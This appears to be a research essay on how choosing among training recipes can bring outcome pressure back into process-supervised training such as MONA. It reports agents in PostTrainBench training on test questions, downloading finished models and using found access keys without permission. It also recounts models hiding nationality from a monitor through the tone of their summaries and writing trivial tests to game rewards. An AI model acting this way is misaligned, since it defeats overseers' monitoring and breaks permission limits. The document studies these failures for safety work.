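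Developers also try to make their measurements more reliable. Ettinger and colleagues grouped similar benchmarks, removed some whose scores varied too much by chance, and used larger samples of questions. These changes help a team recognize a better model, but they also increase outcome pressure, because less noise makes the choice depend more consistently on what the benchmark rewards. To guard against overfitting, the team set aside four benchmarks that it did not use before release.

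### How well small runs predict large ones

Most of these comparisons use models much smaller than the one people will eventually use, so they improve the final model as intended only if the better recipe at a small scale is also better at a large scale. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly by training models on 25 data recipes at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. It used three random starting points for each combination, for a total of 1,050 models.

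The researchers took every pair of recipes and asked whether the small models identified the winner among the large ones:

decision accuracy = (pairs where the small models pick the right winner) / (all pairs)

In each pair of recipes, the better one is the recipe with the higher average score over three full runs at 1 billion parameters. Choosing by the scores of models with 150 million parameters had a decision accuracy of about 80%, meaning it identified the better recipe in about 80% of pairs. The 25 recipes form 300 pairs, so this method was wrong in about 60 of them, compared with about 150 for guessing. Since the smaller models also trained on proportionally less text, a run at 150 million parameters needed only about 2% of the computing of a full run.

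A more elaborate approach is to train models of several sizes, fit a curve to their scores, and extend it to the target size. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of this method, and none led to better decisions than the simpler approach for the same amount of computing.

Prediction accuracy depended heavily on the benchmark. Results on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, were predictable with a tiny fraction of the large runs' computing. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, even the large models gave little useful information until they were partly trained. Predictions also improved when they used the probability a small model gave to the correct answer instead of whether it chose that answer. Several well-known benchmarks then became more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the large runs' computing.

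Predictions from small runs were better when recipes produced clearly different scores and when repeated runs gave similar results. At 1 billion parameters, the scores of repeated runs with the same recipe had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points. Small runs are therefore likely to identify a much worse recipe but may not show which of two good ones is better. As a result, choosing recipes this way puts some optimization pressure on the final model, but less than you would expect from the number of trial runs.

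Small runs can select only for behaviour that small models show. A model with 150 million parameters is unlikely to be able to deceive an overseer, so choosing a data mix by its score would neither detect nor favour a tendency to make larger models more deceptive. The risk of selecting for deception is greater when developers choose among full-size models, as they did with the four learning rates for Olmo 3 and as they do in general when choosing a final checkpoint.

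### How much computing goes into experiments

Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops open AI models, trained its 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3 on 11 trillion tokens. Most of the trial runs used a model of about 1 billion parameters trained on 45 billion tokens, according to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025).

Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* describes a larger trial that compared two designs for attention, the part of a language model that relates words to one another. The developers trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and found that the design using less memory performed as well as the other. They chose it to save memory, so the score served as a minimum standard.

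The blog post *What training a world-class LLM looks like* reports that experiments and debugging for SmolLM3 took more than 160,000 GPU hours. This was more than half the GPU time of the final training run, and so more than a third of the two combined. The share spent comparing recipes must be smaller, because the figure also includes debugging.

Published training costs often leave out the work of choosing a recipe. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took 56 days on 1,024 processors, at a cost of about $2.75 million. That figure mostly covers applying the best recipe, which the team had already developed on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. While developing the reasoning model's recipe, the team used 10 to 20% of its computing budget on testing alone. Developers can therefore learn little about how much selection went into a model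 from the cost of its final run.

### AI agents that search for recipes

AI agents can choose recipes too, and researchers have built benchmarks to measure how well they do it. *PostTrainBench* (March 2026) gives an agent a base model, which has learned to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. The agent has ten hours on one H100, a processor for AI data centres, to raise the model's score on a target benchmark. It finds or makes training data, chooses a recipe, trains the model, measures the result and tries again. The time limit keeps the number of attempts small. If each training run and its test take an hour, the agent can try at most ten recipes one after another.

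The best agent in March averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions of the same models that their developers had prepared for users. On some narrow tasks, agents did better than the developers. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, for example, raised a small Google model's score on a test of calling software functions to 89%, above the official version's score.

Agents improved over the following months. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a paper from November, includes PostTrainBench results for newer agents on one base model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.5%, compared with 44.8% for the official version of that base model. The best agent had gone from less than half of the official score to about four-fifths of it, although the two comparisons use different sets of models.

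The November results also varied greatly between tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.5% on function calling, compared with 84% for the official version, but only 13.6% on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended replies, compared with 49.2%. The agent works towards one benchmark in each run, so these figures do not show that a gain on function calling caused a loss elsewhere. They suggest that agents currently do best where a program can check each answer.

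Other researchers have added more structure to the search, using information from earlier attempts to guide later ones. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several such systems. DataMaster organizes attempts at preparing data as a tree and records what has worked so that later attempts can use it. AutoTrainess gives the agent fixed procedures for planning, training and testing. ANDES produces new training data and uses reports on the model's weaknesses to decide what to produce next.

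RSI-Dojo supplies many training tasks for agents to practise on, and developers can use records of this practice to train a model that is better at finding recipes. If they train on the records that led to high scores, the agent that designs recipes will itself have learned from outcomes.

Some agents in PostTrainBench cheated by training the model on the test questions, or by downloading a finished assistant model instead of training their own. Both methods raise the score without finding a better recipe. Some agents also found access keys for other AI services and used them without permission to generate data. That data may have been useful, but the agents broke a rule to get it.

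In all of these cases, the agent cheated, not the model it was training. This matters for process supervision because a training run can reward only approved steps while the agent setting the recipe works purely for a high score. For example, an agent that can edit the overseer's prompt has a reason to make the overseer more lenient if that leads to more correct final answers. The agent may also put test questions into the training data, where an overseer who judges only the model's steps would not notice them.

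Developers can prevent some cheating by keeping the test questions away from the agent, checking where the final weights came from, and fixing the overseer's prompt in advance. PostTrainBench's abstract says that agents "sometimes" cheat, but it doesn't indicate how often they would with these precautions in place.

### What frontier labs do not publish

Most of the figures on recipe comparisons come from developers who publish unusually detailed accounts of their work. Ettinger and colleagues point out that many other developers release a model's final weights but not its training data or earlier checkpoints. OpenAI and Anthropic do not even release the weights of their leading models.

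Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many recipes these companies compare for a new model, which scores matter most in the final choice, or how often the companies compare schemes of process supervision. The frequency of those scheme comparisons would be the most direct evidence on whether recipe selection brings outcome optimization back into process-supervised training.

Even detailed reports may omit failed attempts. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) warns that published accounts of training "only show what worked". A report that describes one successful overseer prompt might leave out twenty that the developers tried and rejected, and readers would then underestimate how much the results influenced the choice.

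Open developers' practices are only a rough guide to those of the largest companies. A company with more computing power can do more trial runs, but a full-size run of its best model also takes more of it. The company might compare thousands of recipes on small models and only a few at full size.

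## How much pressure a choice among recipes can exert

The number of recipes a developer compares limits how strongly benchmark results can influence the final model. One can measure this limit in bits of information, as a change in probabilities, or in benchmark points. These measures help compare recipe selection with outcome training, but they don't show whether the influence is harmful.

### The size of a choice

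Recording a choice between two recipes takes one bit, a single yes or no. A choice among four takes two bits, and a choice among n takes at most log₂ n. Choosing the best of five training rounds, as Uesato and colleagues did, therefore conveys at most 2.3 bits of information, and choosing the best of 100 recipes conveys at most 6.6. The figure is lower if some candidates were unlikely to be chosen.

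*How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) uses this quantity to study how searching through data leads to false findings. The paper counts every result that an analyst could have reported. In its example, Alice decides in advance to study weight change between two particular dates, then searches 2,000 genes for the one most closely related to it. Bob looks at the data before choosing among three pairs of dates, so he has 6,000 possible results, even if he calculates only some of them. Developers who design a second batch of recipes after seeing the first batch's scores are in Bob's position. They also have to count the batches they would have tried if those scores had been different.

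The change in probabilities is easiest to define for best-of-N, with recipes in place of answers. Suppose a developer draws n recipes at random from a large stock of ideas and keeps the one with the highest score. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the distribution of winners differs from the distribution of ordinary recipes. It is the average, over winners, of the logarithm of how much more likely selection has made them. It has this upper limit:

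KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

The unit is the nat (1.44 bits). To derive the formula, let u be the share of all recipes that score below the winner. All n candidates fall below a given u with probability uⁿ, so selection multiplies the probability of a recipe at level u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. The average logarithm of this factor is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which for 100 recipes is 3.6 nats, or 5.2 bits.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this expression, which many papers had treated as the exact divergence, is only an upper limit. In its counterexample, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, and the better one is chosen whenever it appears. However many answers the model generates, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.7 nats. Similarly, if a developer's recipes produce only two kinds of model in equal numbers,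 comparing thousands of recipes can at most guarantee that the developer gets the better kind.

Selection among n recipes also can't make any kind of model more than n times as likely as before, because a recipe of that kind must be in the pool to win, and the pool contains on average n times as many of them as a single draw. There is no similar limit on how much less likely selection can make a kind of model. If half of all recipes score below some level, the best of 100 scores below it only if all 100 do, which has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a limit of n − 1 − ln n for the divergence with the two distributions swapped, which is about 94 nats for 100 candidates. Selection is therefore much better at eliminating low scorers than at finding rare high scorers.

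The effect in benchmark points depends on how much the scores vary. If they follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the winner's expected lead over the average recipe is at most σ·√(2 ln n). Russo and Zou note that the true value approaches this limit as n grows. For small n it is noticeably lower:

| Recipes compared | Most bits in the choice | Largest KL divergence (nats) | Expected lead of the winner | Limit on the lead |
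|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6σ | 1.2σ |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 1.5σ | 2.1σ |
| 100 | 6.6 | 3.6 | 2.5σ | 3.0σ |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 5.9 | 3.2σ | 3.7σ |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 12.8 | 4.9σ | 5.3σ |

A developer who compares a million recipes instead of 100 does 10,000 times as much work and doesn't quite double the lead.

### A worked example with 100 recipes

In a hypothetical project, a developer trains one model under each of 100 recipes and tests them all on a benchmark of 500 questions. The average model gets 70% right. With unlimited questions, the models' scores would have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points.

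A test of 500 questions adds noise to each score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to the statistics of testing language models, gives the standard error of a score p on n right-or-wrong questions as √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.7 and n = 500, this is 2.05 points, which is larger than the 1.5-point standard deviation of the real differences between recipes. If the noise in each score is independent, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(1.5² + 2.05²), or 2.54 points. The highest score among 100 recipes should then be about 2.5 standard deviations, or 6.4 points, above the average.

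Most of this lead is luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for the part that is real, assuming that true quality and noise are independent and normally distributed:

real share = variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of noise)

Here, real differences between recipes account for 2.25/6.45, or 35%, of the variance in scores. The developer should expect the winner to be about 2.2 points better than the average recipe, and the other 4 points or so of its measured lead to disappear on fresh questions. The choice carries at most 6.6 bits of information, some of which is about noise.

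However, the models all answer the same questions, so their noise is not independent. If the benchmark happens to contain many easy questions, every score goes up and the ranking stays the same. Miller's formula for the standard error of the difference between models A and B takes this into account:

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2·SE(A)·SE(B)·correlation)

When two models have similar accuracy and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference between the scores equals the standard error of one score alone. Without correlation, it would be 1.41 times as large. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the smaller value is a good rule of thumb for many benchmarks. About half of the noise variance therefore cancels out when a developer compares models.

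With half the noise variance, the winner in the example leads by about 5.2 points, of which 2.7 are real. The measured lead is smaller, but the model is better because luck has less influence on which recipe wins. Developers can reduce the noise further by having each model answer every question several times. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that a difference between two typical models must be about 11 points to be statistically significant if one ignores the fact that both models answer the same questions, 8 points if one accounts for it, and 2 to 4 if one also averages over repeated answers. With no noise, the winner in the example would be 3.8 points better than average, which is the most that a choice among these 100 recipes can be expected to achieve.

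A developer can also rely less on the scores. Russo and Zou show that picking at random from the top m₀ of m equally promising results uses only log(m/m₀) of information. Suppose the developer in the original example shortlists the ten best recipes, then chooses among them for reasons unrelated to their scores. This choice carries at most 3.3 bits of information about the results. The chosen recipe would lead by about 4.4 points on average, of which 1.5 would be real improvement. The developer thus gives up 0.7 points of real improvement to halve the benchmark's influence, which may well be worthwhile if the reasons for the final choice include how well people understand the recipe.

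The example assumes that a recipe can score well only through quality or luck. If so, choosing the higher score would always improve expected quality, however many candidates there were. But Gao and colleagues tested best-of-N selection with a reward model, using a larger reward model in place of human judges to measure true quality. As N grew, true quality first rose and then fell, as accuracy had for Cobbe and colleagues. The errors of the model used for selection therefore did not behave like simple random noise. A benchmark may have similar faults, and a recipe that exploits them could win by much more than luck would allow.

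### Information from a training run

Outcome training receives far more information about results than recipe selection does. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study of how to adapt large models efficiently, argues that standard reinforcement learning provides about one bit of information per episode, where an episode is one complete attempt at a task. An episode may contain thousands of tokens, but the update is driven by a single number that measures how much better or worse the attempt was than expected. The researchers trained on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, which provided at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model trained on final answers, went through 5.3 million episodes.

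A million pass/fail episodes can thus provide up to a million bits about results, roughly 150,000 times as many as a choice among 100 recipes. The real figure is lower, because an episode provides a full bit only if success and failure are equally likely. For a success rate p, the average information per episode is

H = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail result carries 0.47 bits of information when the success rate is 90%, and only 0.08 bits when it is 99%. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) use the same entropy formula in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* to argue that k attempts at a problem provide at most k bits of useful information, because everything else in the model's own attempts is noise.

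One of their experiments includes both kinds of pressure. They trained a language model on 7,500 school maths problems in three passes, with four attempts at each problem on each pass. That makes 90,000 episodes, which carry at most 90,000 bits. They also tried seven learning rates and kept the best for each size of update, which is recipe selection and carries at most 2.8 bits.

These are limits on the information that training offers, and a model may absorb much less. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured how much a small model retained about its particular training examples. They made three passes through 2,000 addition problems, with eight attempts per problem in each pass, for a total of 48,000 episodes. Reinforcement learning on correct answers stored about 57 bits specific to those problems. Imitating the correct answers stored about 193 bits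 and led to about the same accuracy. These figures exclude whatever the model learned about addition in general, so they can't be compared directly with the 6.6 bits of a recipe choice.

Small amounts of information can also change a model greatly. Morris and colleagues raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school maths from 76% to 91% by training just 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. About 31 successive choices among 100 recipes would supply the same number of bits. Training a single number raised accuracy by about 4 points. The researchers suggest that the model may already have seen similar problems during its original training, in which case the update mostly brought out an existing skill. The concern remains even then, because a tendency to cheat may also be present in a model already and need only a few bits to bring it out.

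Finding a short description can still take a lot of searching. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) first trained a large update without tight limits on its size, then trained a much smaller one to imitate it. The small update kept 84 to 97% of the larger one's accuracy and was on average almost 15,000 times as compressible. Their mathematical guarantee depends on the size of the final update, not the search that produced it.

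Blind selection and training therefore differ mainly in how much computation each further bit takes. A developer who draws recipes at random must double the number of training runs to gain one more bit. Getting 208 bits this way would take 2²⁰⁸ runs, which is impossible. Morris and colleagues trained a 208-bit update in at most 90,000 episodes, because each training step started from the result of the previous one.

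Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare amounts of optimization across different methods. In their experiments, reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, and choosing among 60,000 answers moved the distribution by only about 10 nats. Some changes to a model increase the divergence without affecting its reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour substantially.

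In process-supervised training, each episode gives information about the overseer's approval, and recipe selection may be the only place where final results come in. If it is, and the developer uses the benchmark only to pick one of 100 models, the system learns at most 6.6 bits from results. Testing those models on 500 questions produces 50,000 right-or-wrong marks, and much more of that information can reach the next model if developers read the failures and write new training data to fix them.

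### Selecting and training against a test

Because of the difference in cost, selection might be safer than training even when both use the same test. Matt MacDermott, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in 2025 about tests for misalignment, meaning goals that a model's developers don't want it to have. Suppose developers have many ideas for training a model, and 10% of those ideas would produce an aligned one. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but a misaligned model that fails the test would pass after a tiny change to its weights.

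If the developers add a penalty for failing the test to the training objective, MacDermott expects the chance that a passing model is aligned to stay at about 10%. Training would make the tiny change that lets misaligned models pass while remaining misaligned. The developers could instead save the test for the end, discard any model that fails and start again with another random idea. Out of 100 ideas, 10 produce aligned models, of which 9 pass, and 90 produce misaligned models, of which 9 also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. The developers would need between five and six attempts on average to get a model that passes.

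MacDermott compares this to looking for a French speaker by asking people to translate one sentence. Among strangers stopped in the street, most who translate it correctly will be real French speakers. A poster announcing the sentence and a large prize will attract people who have looked it up. The 10% is a judgement about what training would do, while the 50% is a calculation that depends heavily on the quality of the test. If only 1% of ideas worked and aligned models were twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a passing model would be aligned only about 2% of the time.

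Choosing recipes by outcomes uses the same arithmetic but may have the opposite effect, because a test of results can favour the models that developers want to avoid. As another illustration, suppose that 10% of recipes yield a model with a hidden exploit, a form of reward hacking. These models pass the developer's benchmark standard 90% of the time, compared with 30% for the others. Out of 1,000 recipes:

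| Stage | Recipes with the exploit | Other recipes | Share with the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before selection | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| After one test | 90 | 270 | 25% |
| After a second, independent test | 81 | 81 | 50% |

Each test triples the odds that a passing model has the exploit, because models with the exploit are three times as likely to pass. A second test very similar to the first would probably raise the odds less, since models without the exploit that passed once would be likely to pass again. If the exploit didn't help models pass, the share of models with it would stay at 10%.

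Setting a minimum standard that many recipes meet applies much less pressure than choosing the highest score, which limits the harm. If a share p of recipes passes, the test can multiply the frequency of any kind of model by at most 1/p. In the example, 36% pass the first test, so even an exploit that always passed could become at most 2.8 times as common. Choosing the best of 100 recipes can make a rare exploit up to 100 times as common.

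Outcome training could do worse than either, because it can change models that had no exploit. If a small change to the weights would give such a model an exploit and raise its reward, training may make that change in nearly every run. Selection can only choose which finished model people will use, without changing any of them.

A published reply to MacDermott accepts the calculation but rejects the general lesson that developers should always keep a test out of training. It writes Bayes' rule for any training method as

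odds of alignment after passing = (pass rate if aligned / pass rate if misaligned) × odds of alignment before the test

Training on a test can make the first factor worse and still improve the second. In MacDermott's example, the odds are 9 × 1/9, so a passing model has a 50% chance of being aligned. Suppose that training on the test from an early stage raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, but made the test useless because every model passed. A passing model would then have a 60% chance of being aligned, and the developers would have been right to train on the test. This might happen if values form early and are hard to change later, while the ability to fool the test appears only in more capable models.

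The reply also points out that ordinary training objectives already contain many signals related to alignment, so there is no starting point without them to preserve. In process supervision, for example, some graders defer to how similar steps turned out. Developers should therefore not assume that results matter only in the final choice.

The reply shows only that training on a test can help, not that it usually does. MacDermott's distinction still holds for a test that training can easily defeat. Similarly, for outcome measures, if training on results would create exploits in models that would otherwise lack them, selecting among finished models is safer than training on results by a margin that bit counts alone don't show.

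### Blind search and rare exploits

A developer can select an exploit only if some recipe in the pool produces it. If the recipes are independent and a share q of them would produce the exploit, the chance that at least one of n does is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With 100 recipes, the chance that at least one produces a given exploit is 63% if the exploit appears in one recipe in 100, and 0.01% if it appears in one in a million. Blind selection is therefore a real danger with common exploits, such as answers that look more complete than they are, and a very small one with elaborate schemes that training rarely produces by chance.

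Reinforcement learning can reach rare behaviour in small steps. Suppose a scheme has 20 parts and a model initially gets each part right half the time, so it carries out the whole scheme in about one attempt in a million. If each part adds a little reward, training can make the parts more common one by one until the model regularly carries out the whole scheme.

Reinforcement learning fails without intermediate rewards, as Tan and colleagues showed. They planted secret codes in the training data that a model could not work out from the question. Imitation stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes, but reinforcement learning stored none. Even when a code appeared 64 times in the data, the model guessed it in at most 10 of 1,536 attempts, too rarely for reinforcement learning to store it. The model never guessed an eight-digit code. Nearly correct guesses earned no reward, so the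 model could not learn a code gradually.

The same obstacle may be greater for selection among recipes, because each attempt is a whole training run. Selection also can't build directly on what one model has learned unless the developer starts the next run from that model's weights.

### When earlier scores guide the search

This reassurance weakens when developers use the results of earlier runs to design later ones. Suppose the 20 parts of the scheme are now settings in a recipe, each with two options, and only one combination out of about a million produces a strong exploit. Drawing 100 recipes at random will almost certainly miss it. But if each correct setting raises the score noticeably, a developer can compare the two options for one setting, keep the better one and go on to the next. This finds the exploit in 20 comparisons, using at most 40 training runs.

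Both searches need about 20 bits to identify the exploit. The blind search needs around a million runs to collect them, while the informed search gets one bit from each comparison. Recipe selection can therefore begin to resemble training when the search is informed. Noisy scores would require more runs or longer tests, but the amount of testing would still grow roughly in proportion to the number of settings instead of doubling with each added setting.

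Real development is somewhere between the two. MacDermott acknowledges that researchers use earlier validation scores to choose what to try next, and that they usually want the highest score, not just a pass, but still sees much of the process as trying things until something works, which is closer to random search than to training. That seems right for a team that tests a few hand-written overseer prompts, but it is much less convincing for an automated agent that revises its recipe after every score.

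The reply recommends that developers with a good test and several attempts use their failures to learn which training ideas are bad and stop using them, instead of drawing from the same list until something passes. This is sensible when the test is hard to fool. If a benchmark rewards an exploit, however, developers using the same method would learn to favour the ideas that lead to the exploit, even though none of them intended it.

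### Correlated ideas

Recipes also tend to resemble one another because the same people write them, using similar data and the same beliefs about what works. A commenter on MacDermott's argument observed that alignment may be easy, so that many ideas succeed, or hard, so that almost none do. Each failed test should therefore, in the commenter's view, lower developers' confidence in their remaining ideas.

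Suppose we change MacDermott's example so that there is an even chance that 20% of the ideas work and an even chance that none do, which keeps the average at 10%. Developers who keep trying until a model passes will always get one eventually, even if every idea is bad. That model is aligned 69% of the time if 20% of the ideas work and never if none do, so the overall probability that it is aligned is 35% instead of 50%. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned, but the chance falls to 34% for one that passes after five failures.

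Correlation between recipes can make exploits either less or more of a problem. If an exploit depends on a web dataset that all 100 recipes use, then either all of the models may have it or none of them. If each recipe has a 1-in-100 chance of producing the exploit, the chance that at least one model has it would then stay at 1 in 100, instead of rising to 63% as it would with independent recipes. But if the exploit does appear, every candidate will have it. Selection doesn't cause the problem in that case, and it can't fix it because there is no clean recipe to choose.

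### One bit can decide a whole training run

Bits measure how many alternatives a choice rules out, not how different those alternatives are. Suppose a developer trains one model with process supervision and another with outcome supervision, then keeps the scheme that scores better. This choice carries at most one bit. But if outcome supervision wins, the developer may use it for a million more episodes, which would bring back the incentive that process supervision was meant to remove.

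Choosing the more lenient of two overseer prompts because it led to better benchmark results can have a similar, less drastic effect. The overseer will apply the lenient standard to every step of the next training run, so the million bits of approval in that run will reflect a slightly different idea of a good step.

The limit on information still matters here, because a person or an automated search must first produce a recipe that leads to dangerous behaviour. A developer who wants to keep outcome pressure low should therefore consider what the options are as well as how many there are, and be most careful with choices that change what the training signal rewards.

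## Myopic training with approval, and the settings that let outcomes in

MONA is a version of process supervision with settings that control how much outcomes can affect the training signal. A developer who adjusts those settings based on measured results may bring back outcome optimization while still calling the method MONA.

### From ordinary reinforcement learning to MONA

Farquhar and colleagues start from the ordinary objective of immediate plus later rewards and remove the later ones, so that the policy maximizes only

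r(sᵢ, aᵢ)

This is myopic, or short-sighted, optimization. It gives an agent no reason to prepare for later steps, whether the preparation is useful or sets up a hack. To bring back useful preparation, they add a second term:

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer must estimate this without seeing what the action led to. An agent writing a report can earn approval for collecting sources, because the overseer can see why they will be useful.

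The change to the training code is small. After each attempt at a task, the researchers split the record into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and run the usual weight update on the separate steps, so a good result at the end can't reinforce the agent's earlier steps.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which the high score requires at least two steps. It does not prevent hacks that fit into one step. For example, an agent that can see the tests for its code may write a program that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer.

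### What the theorem proves

Farquhar and colleagues' theorem about MONA's incentives uses a causal influence diagram, in which arrows point from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The action aᵢ affects the state sᵢ, which affects the next state and the rewards. An agent has a control incentive on a variable if it could get a higher reward by controlling that variable directly.

*Agent Incentives* (2021) provides a test for diagrams with one decision. A control incentive on a variable is possible only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to something the agent is trained to maximize. In ordinary reinforcement learning, there is such a chain to every later reward:

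aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

A MONA agent choosing action aᵢ is trained to maximize only that step's reward, rᵢᴵ, and approval, rᵢᴬ. Later states and rewards affect neither, so the agent has no incentive to control them.

No system that fits the diagram has the incentive if the chain is missing, but a chain shows only that at least one such system has it. The theorem therefore rules out the incentive for MONA systems that fit the diagram, while ordinary reinforcement learning may still be harmless in a particular environment.

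A MONA agent could try to impress the overseer. It could also set up a hack by accident, if the first step happens to look good for other reasons, and then exploit it one step later. Farquhar and colleagues consider this accidental route far less dangerous than training that searches for such hacks.

### Adding a developer to the diagram

The diagram in the MONA paper has no developer. To add one, let R be the choice of recipe and B the final score by which the developer ranks the trained models. The recipe determines the policy and the policy determines the actions, which gives a longer chain:

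R → policy → aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → s_T → B

If we treat R as the single decision, the same test allows a control incentive on every state up to the last one, s_T. This incentive applies to the developer's choice of R, not to the agent's choice of aᵢ. The theorem still holds, because no weight update within a run reinforces an action for what happened later, but it doesn't limit which finished runs the developer keeps. Suppose two MONA runs differ by chance in how much their early steps help a later hack. The difference doesn't affect training, but a developer who ranks the models by B may choose the one that hacks better.

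*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes this more formally. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. An existing thermostat would not adapt if somebody rewired its heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built a different thermostat had they known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. The same applies to most reinforcement learning, where the finished policy is fixed but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

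One can apply this test to MONA by imagining that a trick suddenly doubles the final score. If the overseer's approval stays the same and the trick's benefit comes only in later steps, MONA training produces the same policy as before. But a developer who compares the recipes again might now keep a different policy. The combination of training and the developer's selection therefore adapts to the final score, even though the MONA run alone does not.

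An earlier experiment than MONA shows that this can matter. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had simple agents play a game against their own previous moves. Cooperating lowered an agent's immediate reward by half a point and raised its next reward by a full point. Training counted only the immediate reward, so the agents should have learned never to cooperate. With ordinary myopic training, they almost never cooperated.

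The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, slightly varying settings such as the learning rate. In large populations, the agents often cooperated, although every weight update was still myopic. More frequent selection made the effect stronger. Cooperation appeared even when selection used the reward from only one step. The researchers suspect this happens because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, and so is already receiving the benefit. A developer who measures only short-term results could therefore still select for behaviour that increases later reward.

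Cooperation is harmless in this game. In a simulated news service, however, Krueger and colleagues found that selecting recommendation systems by how accurately they predicted users' clicks improved accuracy but also made users' interests change faster and further. This happened only among systems that were right more than 60% of the time.

Population-based training selects more strongly than most ways of choosing a recipe, because it copies the winners' weights as well as their settings, many times in one run. A developer who starts every run from scratch should see a smaller effect. The experiment more closely matches the situation of a developer who repeatedly picks the best checkpoint and continues training from it.

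Selection could also favour models that have acquired long-term goals. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes expects a capable system to develop some desires about the future even under myopic training, because what it expects to happen is related to what the overseer approves of. Training does not remove these desires as long as they help the system pass the next audit. Byrnes also expects a purely myopic system to be bad at long projects. If both expectations are right, a developer who ranks MONA models by how well their projects turn out will tend to keep those that care about the results. No experiment has yet tested these two speculative claims together.

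### The loan experiment

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both methods. In one environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash decides on invented loan applications. The researchers marked applicants for acceptance if their income exceeded their expenses and for rejection otherwise, then reversed 30% of these labels at random. They then made everyone marked for acceptance Welsh and everyone marked for rejection English. As a result, nationality always predicts the marked decision, while cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time.

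The model works in two steps. It summarizes the application, then decides from the summary without seeing the original. A second model acts as a monitor and penalizes summaries that mention or hint at nationality. A decision that matches the label earns 1 point and any other decision loses 1, so the best possible average without using nationality is

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored above 0.4, but the monitor hardly ever penalized them. They had learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. In one example, a Welsh teacher earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary said she had a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the summary stressed how little disposable income she had.

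To check that nationality caused the decisions, the researchers swapped it in the test applications and left everything else unchanged, including the labels. The ordinary models' reward fell sharply, while the MONA models scored about 0.4 both before and after the swap. The MONA training had never reinforced a summary based on the decision that followed.

In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so mentioning nationality earned a reward. The model still avoided mentioning it and encoded it in the tone, which suggests that the monitor didn't teach the ordinary models to hide nationality. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began. A developer could therefore get concealed reasoning without training a model to avoid a monitor.

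### The test-writing experiment

In the second environment, the same kind of model receives a programming problem, writes ten tests for a solution, and then writes the solution. An AI grader checks whether the tests are valid and correct, but not whether they cover the whole problem. The solution earns reward for the share of the model's own tests that it passes, with a small penalty for length.

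After about 500 training steps, the ordinary models had learned to make the tests trivial. On a list-sorting problem, one model wrote the same test ten times, using the numbers 1 to 5 already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged and passed every time. Later in training, the models usually repeated one test and wrote a program that always gave the same answer.

The ordinary models earned more measured reward than the MONA models but did worse on good tests that the researchers kept out of training. MONA models kept writing varied tests because the training never rewarded them for making the next step easier. The result held across ten runs of each method. But the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer, since it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to what would happen with a model that tried to write good code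 from the start.

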